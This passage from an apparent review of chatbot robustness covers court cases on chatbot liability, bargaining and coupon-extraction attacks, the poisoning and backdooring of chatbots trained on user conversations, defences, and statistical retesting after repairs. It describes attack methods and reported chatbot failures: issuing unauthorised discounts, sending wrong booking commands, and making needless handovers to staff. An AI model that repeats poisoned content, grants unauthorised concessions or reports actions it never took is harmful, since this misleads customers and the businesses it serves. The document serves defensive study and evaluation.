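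The clinic must reimburse €260 for the association's warning letter and pay the costs of the case. It can also be fined up to €250,000 for each future breach for which it is at fault. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final when *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) summarised it in June.

Moffatt won partly because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company in the same position might defend itself with records of thorough tests. In the German case, as Eckert explains, even correct programming would not have prevented liability under unfair competition law. Test records might still matter there if the association later sought a fine, since a fine requires fault. They could also hurt a company that had found an error in testing and left it in place. These points about test records are inferences from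 the two decisions, which don't address adversarial testing.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) sees the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that they should, because a company would be liable for the same errors if its human employees made them. Another, practical argument for this rule is that the company can test the chatbot before a customer relies on it. But one case is a small-claims decision and the other is open to appeal, so they are weak evidence of a general trend. Both also concern false information rather than harmful actions, such as an agent cancelling the wrong booking.

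### Promises that a customer worked for

Unlike the customers in the two court cases, a customer who bargains with a chatbot has a reason to want a false answer and may profit from the mistake.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British business's chatbot to create a discount and then keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. This case is the closest real counterpart to the bargaining attacker of Cheng and colleagues, but the evidence for it is a social media post.

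A Canadian case from 2026 is better documented, but it involved no attacker. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his car. "Quinn", a chatbot he took for a salesperson, texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car loan. An employee then phoned to withdraw the offer and said the real figure was C$20,000. The dealer honoured the original offer after CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, asked about it.

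The dealer's sales manager said a colleague's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the dealer's price, and that the chatbot was only supposed to pass on offers made by humans. But when Giacomelli asked for C$28,500 to see what would happen, the chatbot told him that the amount seemed reasonable and that the team would consider it. A simulated customer who made a counter-offer could have revealed this behaviour before a real customer did.

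*Jalopnik* presents Canadian law as favoring Giacomelli, but no court ruled on his offer, and the prospect of bad publicity may have mattered more to the dealer. The law is even less clear about the 80% discount. An agent who only appears to have authority can still bind a company, and a shop's chatbot that issues a working coupon code might appear to have that authority. But someone who has spent an hour persuading a chatbot will struggle to claim that he reasonably believed the result. Moffatt had to prove reasonable reliance, and a court that applied the same test to a deliberate attacker would probably reject the claim.

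A business with an automated ordering system may still lose money if it ships the goods before anyone notices the discount. Whatever its legal rights, it would then have to recover the goods from the customer.

### Chatbots that train on their own conversations

An attacker's messages can affect the replies other users get if the company later trains the chatbot on those messages. Weeks and colleagues studied this danger for toxic language, but irrelevant or long-winded replies could spread the same way. In dialogue-based learning, the developer periodically collects recent conversations and trains the chatbot to write what its users wrote at each point. The developer doesn't train the chatbot to imitate its own replies, because that would reinforce its mistakes.

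Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations on Twitter, is the best-known real case of malicious users teaching a chatbot toxic language. Microsoft quickly removed it. Little technical information about the incident is public, so Weeks and colleagues reproduced this kind of attack with two small chatbots. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and automated attackers wrote toxic messages in some of the conversations.

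The most effective attacker was a chatbot trained to write toxic replies that fitted the conversation. When it had joined 1% of the conversations, the retrained chatbots gave toxic replies to 0.12% and 0.20% of harmless messages. When it had joined 30%, the rates were about 22% and 8%. Toxic tweets picked at random had much less effect, with rates of 1.5% and 0.6%. BlenderBot, which its developers had trained on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy, was the more resistant chatbot.

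An attacker would need to take part in a large share of conversations to ruin such a chatbot, which would be difficult if the chatbot has millions of users. But even if only 0.20% of replies were toxic, a service that sends 100,000 replies a day would send 200 toxic ones. The software that counted toxic replies was conservative and missed about a third of the toxic examples in its own test, so the true rates may be higher.

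The attacker can also try to create a backdoor, so that the chatbot behaves normally until someone uses a particular word or phrase. An ordinary user who happened to write it would get the toxic reply. Weeks and colleagues found backdoors harder to create in chatbots than in classifiers.

What a chatbot learns from the attacks in the earlier sections depends on which messages become training examples. Suppose a DGSlow attacker sends "I take pretty much only fish" and gets a long, incoherent reply. Under the scheme that Weeks and colleagues used, the attacker's odd sentence is a training example but the reply is not, although the reply may be part of the history that the chatbot reads before the next example. The chatbot would therefore learn to imitate the attacker's messages rather than its own incoherent replies.

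Sincere users could have a similar effect, since a chatbot trained on many messages like "Book train, 2" might start to write that way itself. This is conjecture, but even training without an attacker had mixed effects on quality in the experiment. An automated coherence score rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for one chatbot and fell from 0.84 to 0.79 for BlenderBot. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, so training on real people might give different results.

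In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against toxic training data. A language model flags conversations that seem toxic, and a harmless reply replaces the toxic one in each. After ordinary training, a second training stage makes the chatbot more likely to give the harmless replies and less likely to give the toxic ones. Cheruvu and colleagues report that the defence works even when the flagging model misses most examples of one kind of toxicity.

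This defence offers little protection against a loss of quality, because a rambling or irrelevant message isn't toxic and would pass the filter. One version replaces every flagged reply with the same sentence, in which the chatbot apologises for not knowing what to say and thanks the user for talking to it. If the filter flagged too many harmless conversations, the chatbot would learn to give this useless answer to ordinary questions. The other version should reduce this problem, because a language model writes a new reply to suit each conversation.

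It is unclear how much of this applies to today's commercial assistants. Weeks and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT's developer claimed to update it on user conversations, but a company can filter, rewrite or rate those conversations first, and the outcome would depend on these steps, which outsiders can't see. If a company used the chatbot's own replies as training examples, for instance those that users rated highly, bad replies could be among them, which doesn't happen under the experiment's scheme.

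### Replies that strangers read

A chatbot that answers in a public thread can harm people who never spoke to it. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) summarises a Hamburg case about Grok, a chatbot that posts replies on the social network X. Grok posted a false statement that a German association received government funding. The court held that operators are liable for such statements if the public can read them.

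Another German court reached a similar conclusion about Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results. According to ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026), the answers had falsely linked two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes, and Google did not make a correction when the publishers demanded one. AI Overviews is a search feature rather than a conversation partner, but the publishers, much like the association, were harmed by a false statement that other people read.

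An attacker could do this on purpose, for example by asking leading questions in a public thread until the chatbot repeats a false claim about a competitor. The attacker would receive the bad reply first, as in the original objection, but the competitor would be harmed. Weeks and colleagues describe a related danger in group conversations, where someone who knows a backdoor phrase can use it to expose everyone present to a toxic reply. The two court cases support the underlying harm, but neither of these scenarios has comparable support.

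Most of the damage in the earlier experiments would matter much less in public. A rambling reply about fish wastes a little of each reader's time and may embarrass the company, while a short, fluent falsehood about a named business can drive customers away from it. A test that measures only length and word overlap would score the rambling reply as worse, even though the falsehood can do more harm.

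A chatbot's public replies can also end up in other chatbots' training data. Cheruvu and colleagues point out that developers who collect training data from forums may pick up toxic conversations even when nobody planted them. False or incoherent posts by a chatbot could spread the same way and reach the users of a company that had no part in the original conversation.

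## Making the chatbot more robust and checking the gain

A developer who finds a weakness can retrain the chatbot, change how it conducts a conversation, or add software that checks messages and replies. All three have raised scores in published tests, but many of these tests used the same attack or the same simulated user before and after the repair, which makes it harder to tell whether customers would notice the improvement.

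### Training on altered messages

In 2018, Niu and Bansal further trained their chatbots on altered messages paired with the original reference replies. When an edit is harmless, this teaches the chatbot that the same reply still fits. Rewritten sentences had done the most damage to VHRED, their Ubuntu support chatbot. After training on such sentences, its verb score on them rose from 4.25 to 5.89, close to the 5.94 it had originally reached on unaltered messages.

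Training VHRED on all five kinds of harmless edit together also improved its replies to unaltered messages, raising its verb score from 5.94 to 6.74 and its noun score from 3.52 to 3.97. Human raters compared about 100 pairs of replies and preferred the retrained chatbot in 49% and the original in 28%. Training on a single kind of edit had less certain benefits. After training on paraphrased words, the automatic scores rose, but raters slightly preferred the original chatbot, by 41% to 37%. Some of these gains may come from the extra training time. Training the original chatbot for equally long on unaltered messages would test this.

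Edits that change the meaning need a different method, because the old reply no longer fits. Niu and Bansal added a penalty to the training:

max(0, 0.1 + log *p*(*r* | *x′*) − log *p*(*r* | *x*))

Here *r* is the reference reply, *x* the original message and *x′* the message with "not" added. The penalty disappears once the reply is about 11% more probable after the original message than after the negated one. VHRED's verb score on negated messages fell from 6.06 to 5.01, as intended. But the penalty only pushes the chatbot away from one reply, without teaching it how to answer someone who doesn't want to install Ubuntu.

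### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

A chatbot trained on one fixed attack may learn to resist only that attack. Cheng and colleagues therefore alternated between training the target to bargain better against the black-box attacker and training the attacker to beat the updated target in their bargaining game. They then tested the retrained target against this attacker and several white-box ones. The table shows how many points ahead of the target each attacker finished.

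| Attacker | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, the kind used in training | 2.32 | −1.80 |
| White-box, makes the target lower its demands | 0.77 | −1.77 |
| White-box, makes the target stop bargaining | 4.95 | 4.52 |
| White-box, combines both and chooses its moment | 5.78 | 3.98 |

After retraining, the black-box attacker went from winning to losing, but the attacker that makes the target stop bargaining kept nearly all its lead. White-box attackers use the retrained target's own weights to search for a new sentence in every game, so they test whether retraining removed the weakness or only moved it. Cheng and colleagues write that sentences which quickly end the bargaining became much harder to find, but the third row of the table gives little support for that claim.

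Making the chatbot more robust also improved its results against an ordinary opponent. The share of games that ended in a deal rose from 76% to 92%, and both sides scored more as a result.

### Training on difficult customers

Companies often fine-tune a small model on their own tasks because it is cheaper to run. Shim and colleagues did this by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3b-instruct to imitate 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini was the agent. In one version, all the customers were cooperative. In another, 40% were cooperative and each of the four difficult behaviours made up 15%.

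The version trained only on cooperative customers completed 91.6% of bookings with such customers, but only 61.2% with customers who asked for unavailable things. It had learned the usual course of a booking but not what to do when a request was impossible, and it looked up the same tool instructions 1.86 times per conversation, compared with 0.07 times with cooperative customers. On average, it completed 78.8% of bookings across all five kinds of customer. Adding difficult customers to the training raised this average to 86.9%, with the total number of conversations unchanged.

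The chatbot still did worst with incomplete messages, succeeding 78.4% of the time. Shim and colleagues therefore trained a third version, in which incomplete messages made up 30% of the conversations and each of the other difficult behaviours made up 10%. Success with incomplete messages rose to 82.3%, success with cooperative, digressing and impatient customers fell by about two points each, and average success was 86.6%. Differences of this size could be due to chance, since each figure is based on 356 runs, so the trade-off is plausible but unproven. A company whose customers mostly type on phones might still prefer the third version.

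Training can also help with requests that arrive in pieces. *Found in Conversation* reports a method that recovered 75% to 100% of the performance lost on maths problems and needed little further training to work on other tasks. However, the smallest model became worse at handling requests given all at once.

### How the choice of simulator affects the trained assistant

Training an assistant with a simulated user fits it to that simulator, which may not behave like a real customer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* measures how much this matters. The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a person, and another had been fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. LLM judges scored the conversations.

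The table shows those scores, out of 100, and how often people preferred each trained assistant to the untrained one. The "new simulator" was fine-tuned on a separate set of real messages, and no assistant had trained with it.

| Assistant's training partner | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with new simulator | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
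| Simulator trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when the same simulator tested it, but people showed no clear preference between the trained and untrained assistants (the 95% interval for their preference was 46.5% to 54.9%). Testing only with the simulator used in training would therefore have overstated the gain.

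Adding personas, including an impatient one, to the role-playing simulator helped on a separate benchmark of real requests but didn't close the gap. A bigger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a bigger model fine-tuned on real messages did.

The 283 participants worked on writing tasks, where an assistant has to adapt to what the person wants. On maths and coding, the benchmark showed no significant difference between the two training partners. Booking a train has a correct outcome, as maths does, so the gains of Shim and colleagues may transfer to people better than these results suggest. But nobody has tested their fine-tuned agents with people.

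### Restating the request

Some weaknesses can be fixed without retraining the chatbot. If it loses track of a request that arrives in pieces, the software around it can repeat the pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on programming, database, tool-calling and maths tasks. The recap version adds a message at the end that repeats everything the user has said, while in the snowball version every message repeats all the earlier ones.

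| Model | Complete request | In pieces | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss, but it isn't practical because nobody knows which message in a live conversation will be the last. The snowball version avoids that problem but helped less. Laban and colleagues estimate that it recovers 15% to 20% of the loss, which fits GPT-4o, though their figures for GPT-4o-mini imply about 31%. The snowball version also makes the conversation longer. If a request is split into six pieces, the user's messages contain 21 pieces in total instead of six.

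Restating works better when the chatbot searches documents for its answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* found that restating could recover most or all of the loss, provided the restated message also worked well as a search query.

A more thorough approach is to replace the old conversation with a single specification of the user's request. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a system that writes this specification from the user's messages and has the model answer it. With gpt-5.4-mini, this raised accuracy on 107 database requests from 56.1% to 75.7%. Joining the user's messages without rewriting them gave 63.6%, so writing the specification seems to account for much of the gain. On 100 programming requests, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.0%. The system needs at least one more model step, and a mistake in the specification would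 affect everything that follows. Showing the user the specification would let them correct mistakes.

### Asking, confirming, declining and handing over

When the user hasn't given a fact, restating can't supply it, so the chatbot has to ask. Most models usually answer anyway. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* scored models on whether they declined to answer while information was missing, and most scored only about 0.2 to 0.4. The paper's method rewards the model during training both for correct answers and for abstaining when the problem can't yet be solved. This improved both abilities, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on examples was not effective. A customer service agent would also need to name the missing fact so that the customer knows what to provide.

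Confirmation matters most before a step that is hard to undo. In one of the StressSim conversations, the agent moved a restaurant booking when the customer was asking about a train. If it had first asked "Shall I move your table from Sunday at noon to Monday at 17:00?", a real customer would have said no. The question adds a turn, but if answering it takes ten seconds and repairing a wrong cancellation takes twenty minutes, confirmation saves time overall when it prevents more than one such mistake per 120 questions.

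Instructing the agent to confirm isn't enough. τ-bench's shop rules already require the customer's consent, but in another StressSim conversation the agent confirmed the right replacement chair and then sent a command that listed the old chair as its own replacement. The software can guard against this by writing the confirmation question from the command's actual contents and sending the command only after the customer agrees. It should also build the success message from the system's response, so that the agent can't report a return it never submitted. Neither Shim and colleagues nor the StressSim researchers compared agents with and without such a step, so its effect on success rates remains to be measured.

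When a customer asks for something the tools can't do, the agent should say so once and ask whether to go ahead without it. For example, it could say, "I can't reserve a window seat. Would you still like the 9:15 train?" This answers the request and returns to the booking. The fine-tuning results suggest agents can learn this, since training on difficult customers raised success with unavailable requests more than with any other behaviour.

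Agents should sometimes hand a conversation over to a person, but they are poor at judging when. In Shim and colleagues' early trial, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 handed over 27 of 240 conversations with cooperative customers, 78 with customers who wanted unavailable things and 75 with impatient ones. In the eight τ-bench tasks where a handover is the correct solution, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 30 of 32 runs with cooperative customers but only 23 of 32 when the customers also asked for unavailable things. A written rule might help, such as handing over when the main request is impossible or has failed twice, but not merely because the customer is angry. The tester should count necessary and unnecessary handovers separately, because an agent could avoid all wrong bookings by handing over every customer.

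### Checking messages on the way in

The simplest input check rejects gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is high for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) reports that an older attack produced strings of unrelated words with a perplexity of about 10 million, compared with 39 for unaltered messages, so a filter would easily catch them. The paper's own attack wrote fluent messages with a perplexity of about 160, and a filter strict enough to catch those would probably also reject messages from sincere customers who type in fragments.

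Another option is to repair a message instead of rejecting it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) places a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites ambiguous messages as explicit instructions, following guidelines drawn from earlier successful and failed conversations. This significantly reduces the performance loss in multi-turn conversations, but the paper acknowledges that the simulated users in current benchmarks behave much alike. The mediator can also misread a message, for example by changing "the same day" to Monday when the customer meant Sunday. The assistant then never sees the ambiguity, so it has no reason to ask which day the customer meant.

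### Checking replies on the way out

A length limit of, say, 20 tokens would counter attacks like DGSlow, which raised one chatbot's average reply from about 15 tokens to 39. But it would also cut off good replies that run longer, and it would leave any nonsense in the first 20 tokens. A limit suits a small-talk chatbot better than a general assistant, whose replies have no normal length. The software could instead have the model shorten unusually long replies, though each one would take another model call.

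Mehrabi and colleagues developed a more selective check for toxic replies. If a classifier labels the chatbot's reply toxic, one program finds the word in the reply that most influenced the label. A second program finds the word in the user's message that most influenced the chatbot to write that toxic word. The software then hides the user's word from the chatbot, has it write a new reply, and repeats the process if the new reply is also toxic.

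The researchers tested the defence on a small DialoGPT model. According to its built-in classifier, the defence removed every toxic reply, usually after masking a single word. Changing the subject whenever a reply was toxic did equally well by that measure, but human raters found the replacement replies much less relevant. When the researchers attacked the chatbot themselves, one round of masking reduced toxic replies by 70%.

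The size of the gain depended on which classifier measured it. In a further test, GPT-2 continued 100,000 text prompts with and without the defence. The defence reduced toxic continuations by 81% according to its own classifier, but by only 31% and 23% according to two others.

Adapting masking to reply quality would be harder. In the fish conversation, the check would have to detect that the remark about IRC was irrelevant, trace it to a word such as "think", and hide that word. Relevance graders make many mistakes, and the cause may not be a single word. In "Book train, 2", hiding "2" by mistake would remove the number of passengers. The evidence also comes from small models in 2022, so it doesn't show whether masking would help a current assistant.

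### How an apparent gain can mislead

Retraining changes the chatbot, so an attack tuned to the old version may fail simply because it no longer fits. For example, StressSim's instructions for two smaller models had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who reruns old instructions could therefore record a gain after any retraining, even on unrelated data. To measure how much of the gain comes from this mismatch, the tester could retrain a copy of the chatbot without difficult users and run the same attack on it.

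The chatbot may also have learned something true only of the simulator. Shim and colleagues used the same simulator for training and testing, and its customers always resend details lost when a message was cut off. A chatbot that learned to wait for those details would do well in the test but badly with a customer who thinks he has already sent them.

A small loss in ordinary conversations can outweigh the gain in difficult ones, because ordinary conversations are much more common. If 5% of customers are difficult and the repair raises their success rate by 10 percentage points, the overall rate rises by half a point. A fall of just over half a point among the other 95% would cancel that gain.

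Testing only on past failures also exaggerates the gain, because some of those failures were bad luck and the chatbot would succeed on another attempt without any repair. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* first tested its method on requests that GPT-5-mini had failed most often, warned of this effect, and then repeated the database test on the full set.

### Retesting after a repair

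1. **Set the rules first.** Choose the measure of success and the largest acceptable loss in ordinary conversations before seeing any results. Keep back some tasks that played no part in training or in the search for attacks.

2. **Run unaltered conversations.** This takes more of them than one might expect. If about 92% succeed both before and after the repair, ruling out a loss of more than two points takes roughly 1,400 independent conversations with each version.

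3. **Search for a new attack.** Give the attacker the same budget against the old and new versions, and score both on fresh conversations. Add an attacker of a different type, as Cheng and colleagues did.

4. **Test behaviour that the chatbot hasn't trained on.** Train one version on three difficult behaviours and test it on the fourth. If success with the fourth doesn't improve, the chatbot has probably learned how to handle particular customers and not difficulty in general.

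5. **Change the simulator.** Use another model to play the user, preferably one fine-tuned on real messages, and another model to judge the results.

6. **Include real people.** Assign them to the old or new version at random without telling them which it is. With 400 people per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. A smaller group can still reveal new kinds of failure, but it can't confirm a small gain.

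7. **Report the costs.** Give the number of turns, tokens, handovers and discarded conversations for both versions, since a chatbot that asks five extra questions per booking may succeed more often and still annoy its customers.

### A before-and-after comparison

In the results of Shim and colleagues, the "before" column shows the version trained only on cooperative customers, and the "after" column shows the version trained on an even mixture of difficult ones. Each success rate covers 89 booking tasks with four runs each. The first interval treats all 356 runs as independent. The second assumes that the four runs of a task always have the same result, which leaves only 89 independent observations. The actual uncertainty probably lies between the two.

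| Customer | Before | After | Change in points | 95% interval, 356 runs | 95% interval, 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% | +1.9 | −2.0 to +5.8 | −5.8 to +9.6 |
| Unavailable requests | 61.2% | 85.7% | +24.5 | +18.3 to +30.7 | +12.0 to +37.0 |
| Digression | 83.1% | 87.4% | +4.3 | −0.9 to +9.5 | −6.1 to +14.7 |
| Impatience | 85.1% | 89.6% | +4.5 | −0.4 to +9.4 | −5.2 to +14.2 |
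| Incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% | +5.4 | −0.9 to +11.7 | −7.2 to +18.0 |

For unavailable requests, the margin of error comes from

1.96 × √(0.612 × 0.388 / 356 + 0.857 × 0.143 / 356) = 0.062

or 6.2 points. Using 89 in place of 356 doubles it.

Only the gain for unavailable requests is clear whether or not the runs are independent. It accounts for 60% of the rise in the average from 78.8% to 86.9%. The other four gains are all positive and average 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.6 points if the runs are independent and about 5 if they aren't. Some general improvement is therefore likely but not certain. The results show no sign of harm to cooperative customers, though they don't rule out a loss of two points.

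Matching the runs task by task would usually give a narrower interval, because both versions face the same easy and hard tasks. The tester counts the cases where only the new version succeeds and those where only the old one does. In one comparison in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations*, only the new method succeeded in 350 cases and only the old one in 93, a gain of 15.4 points for the new method. If every case were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 13 to 18 points. Grouping the cases by problem widened it to 11.5 to 19.4 points.

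All these intervals account only for random variation in the test conversations. Fine-tuning the same model again on the same data could also shift its success rate by a few points, so a developer who wants to claim a gain of that size has to repeat both the training and the test.
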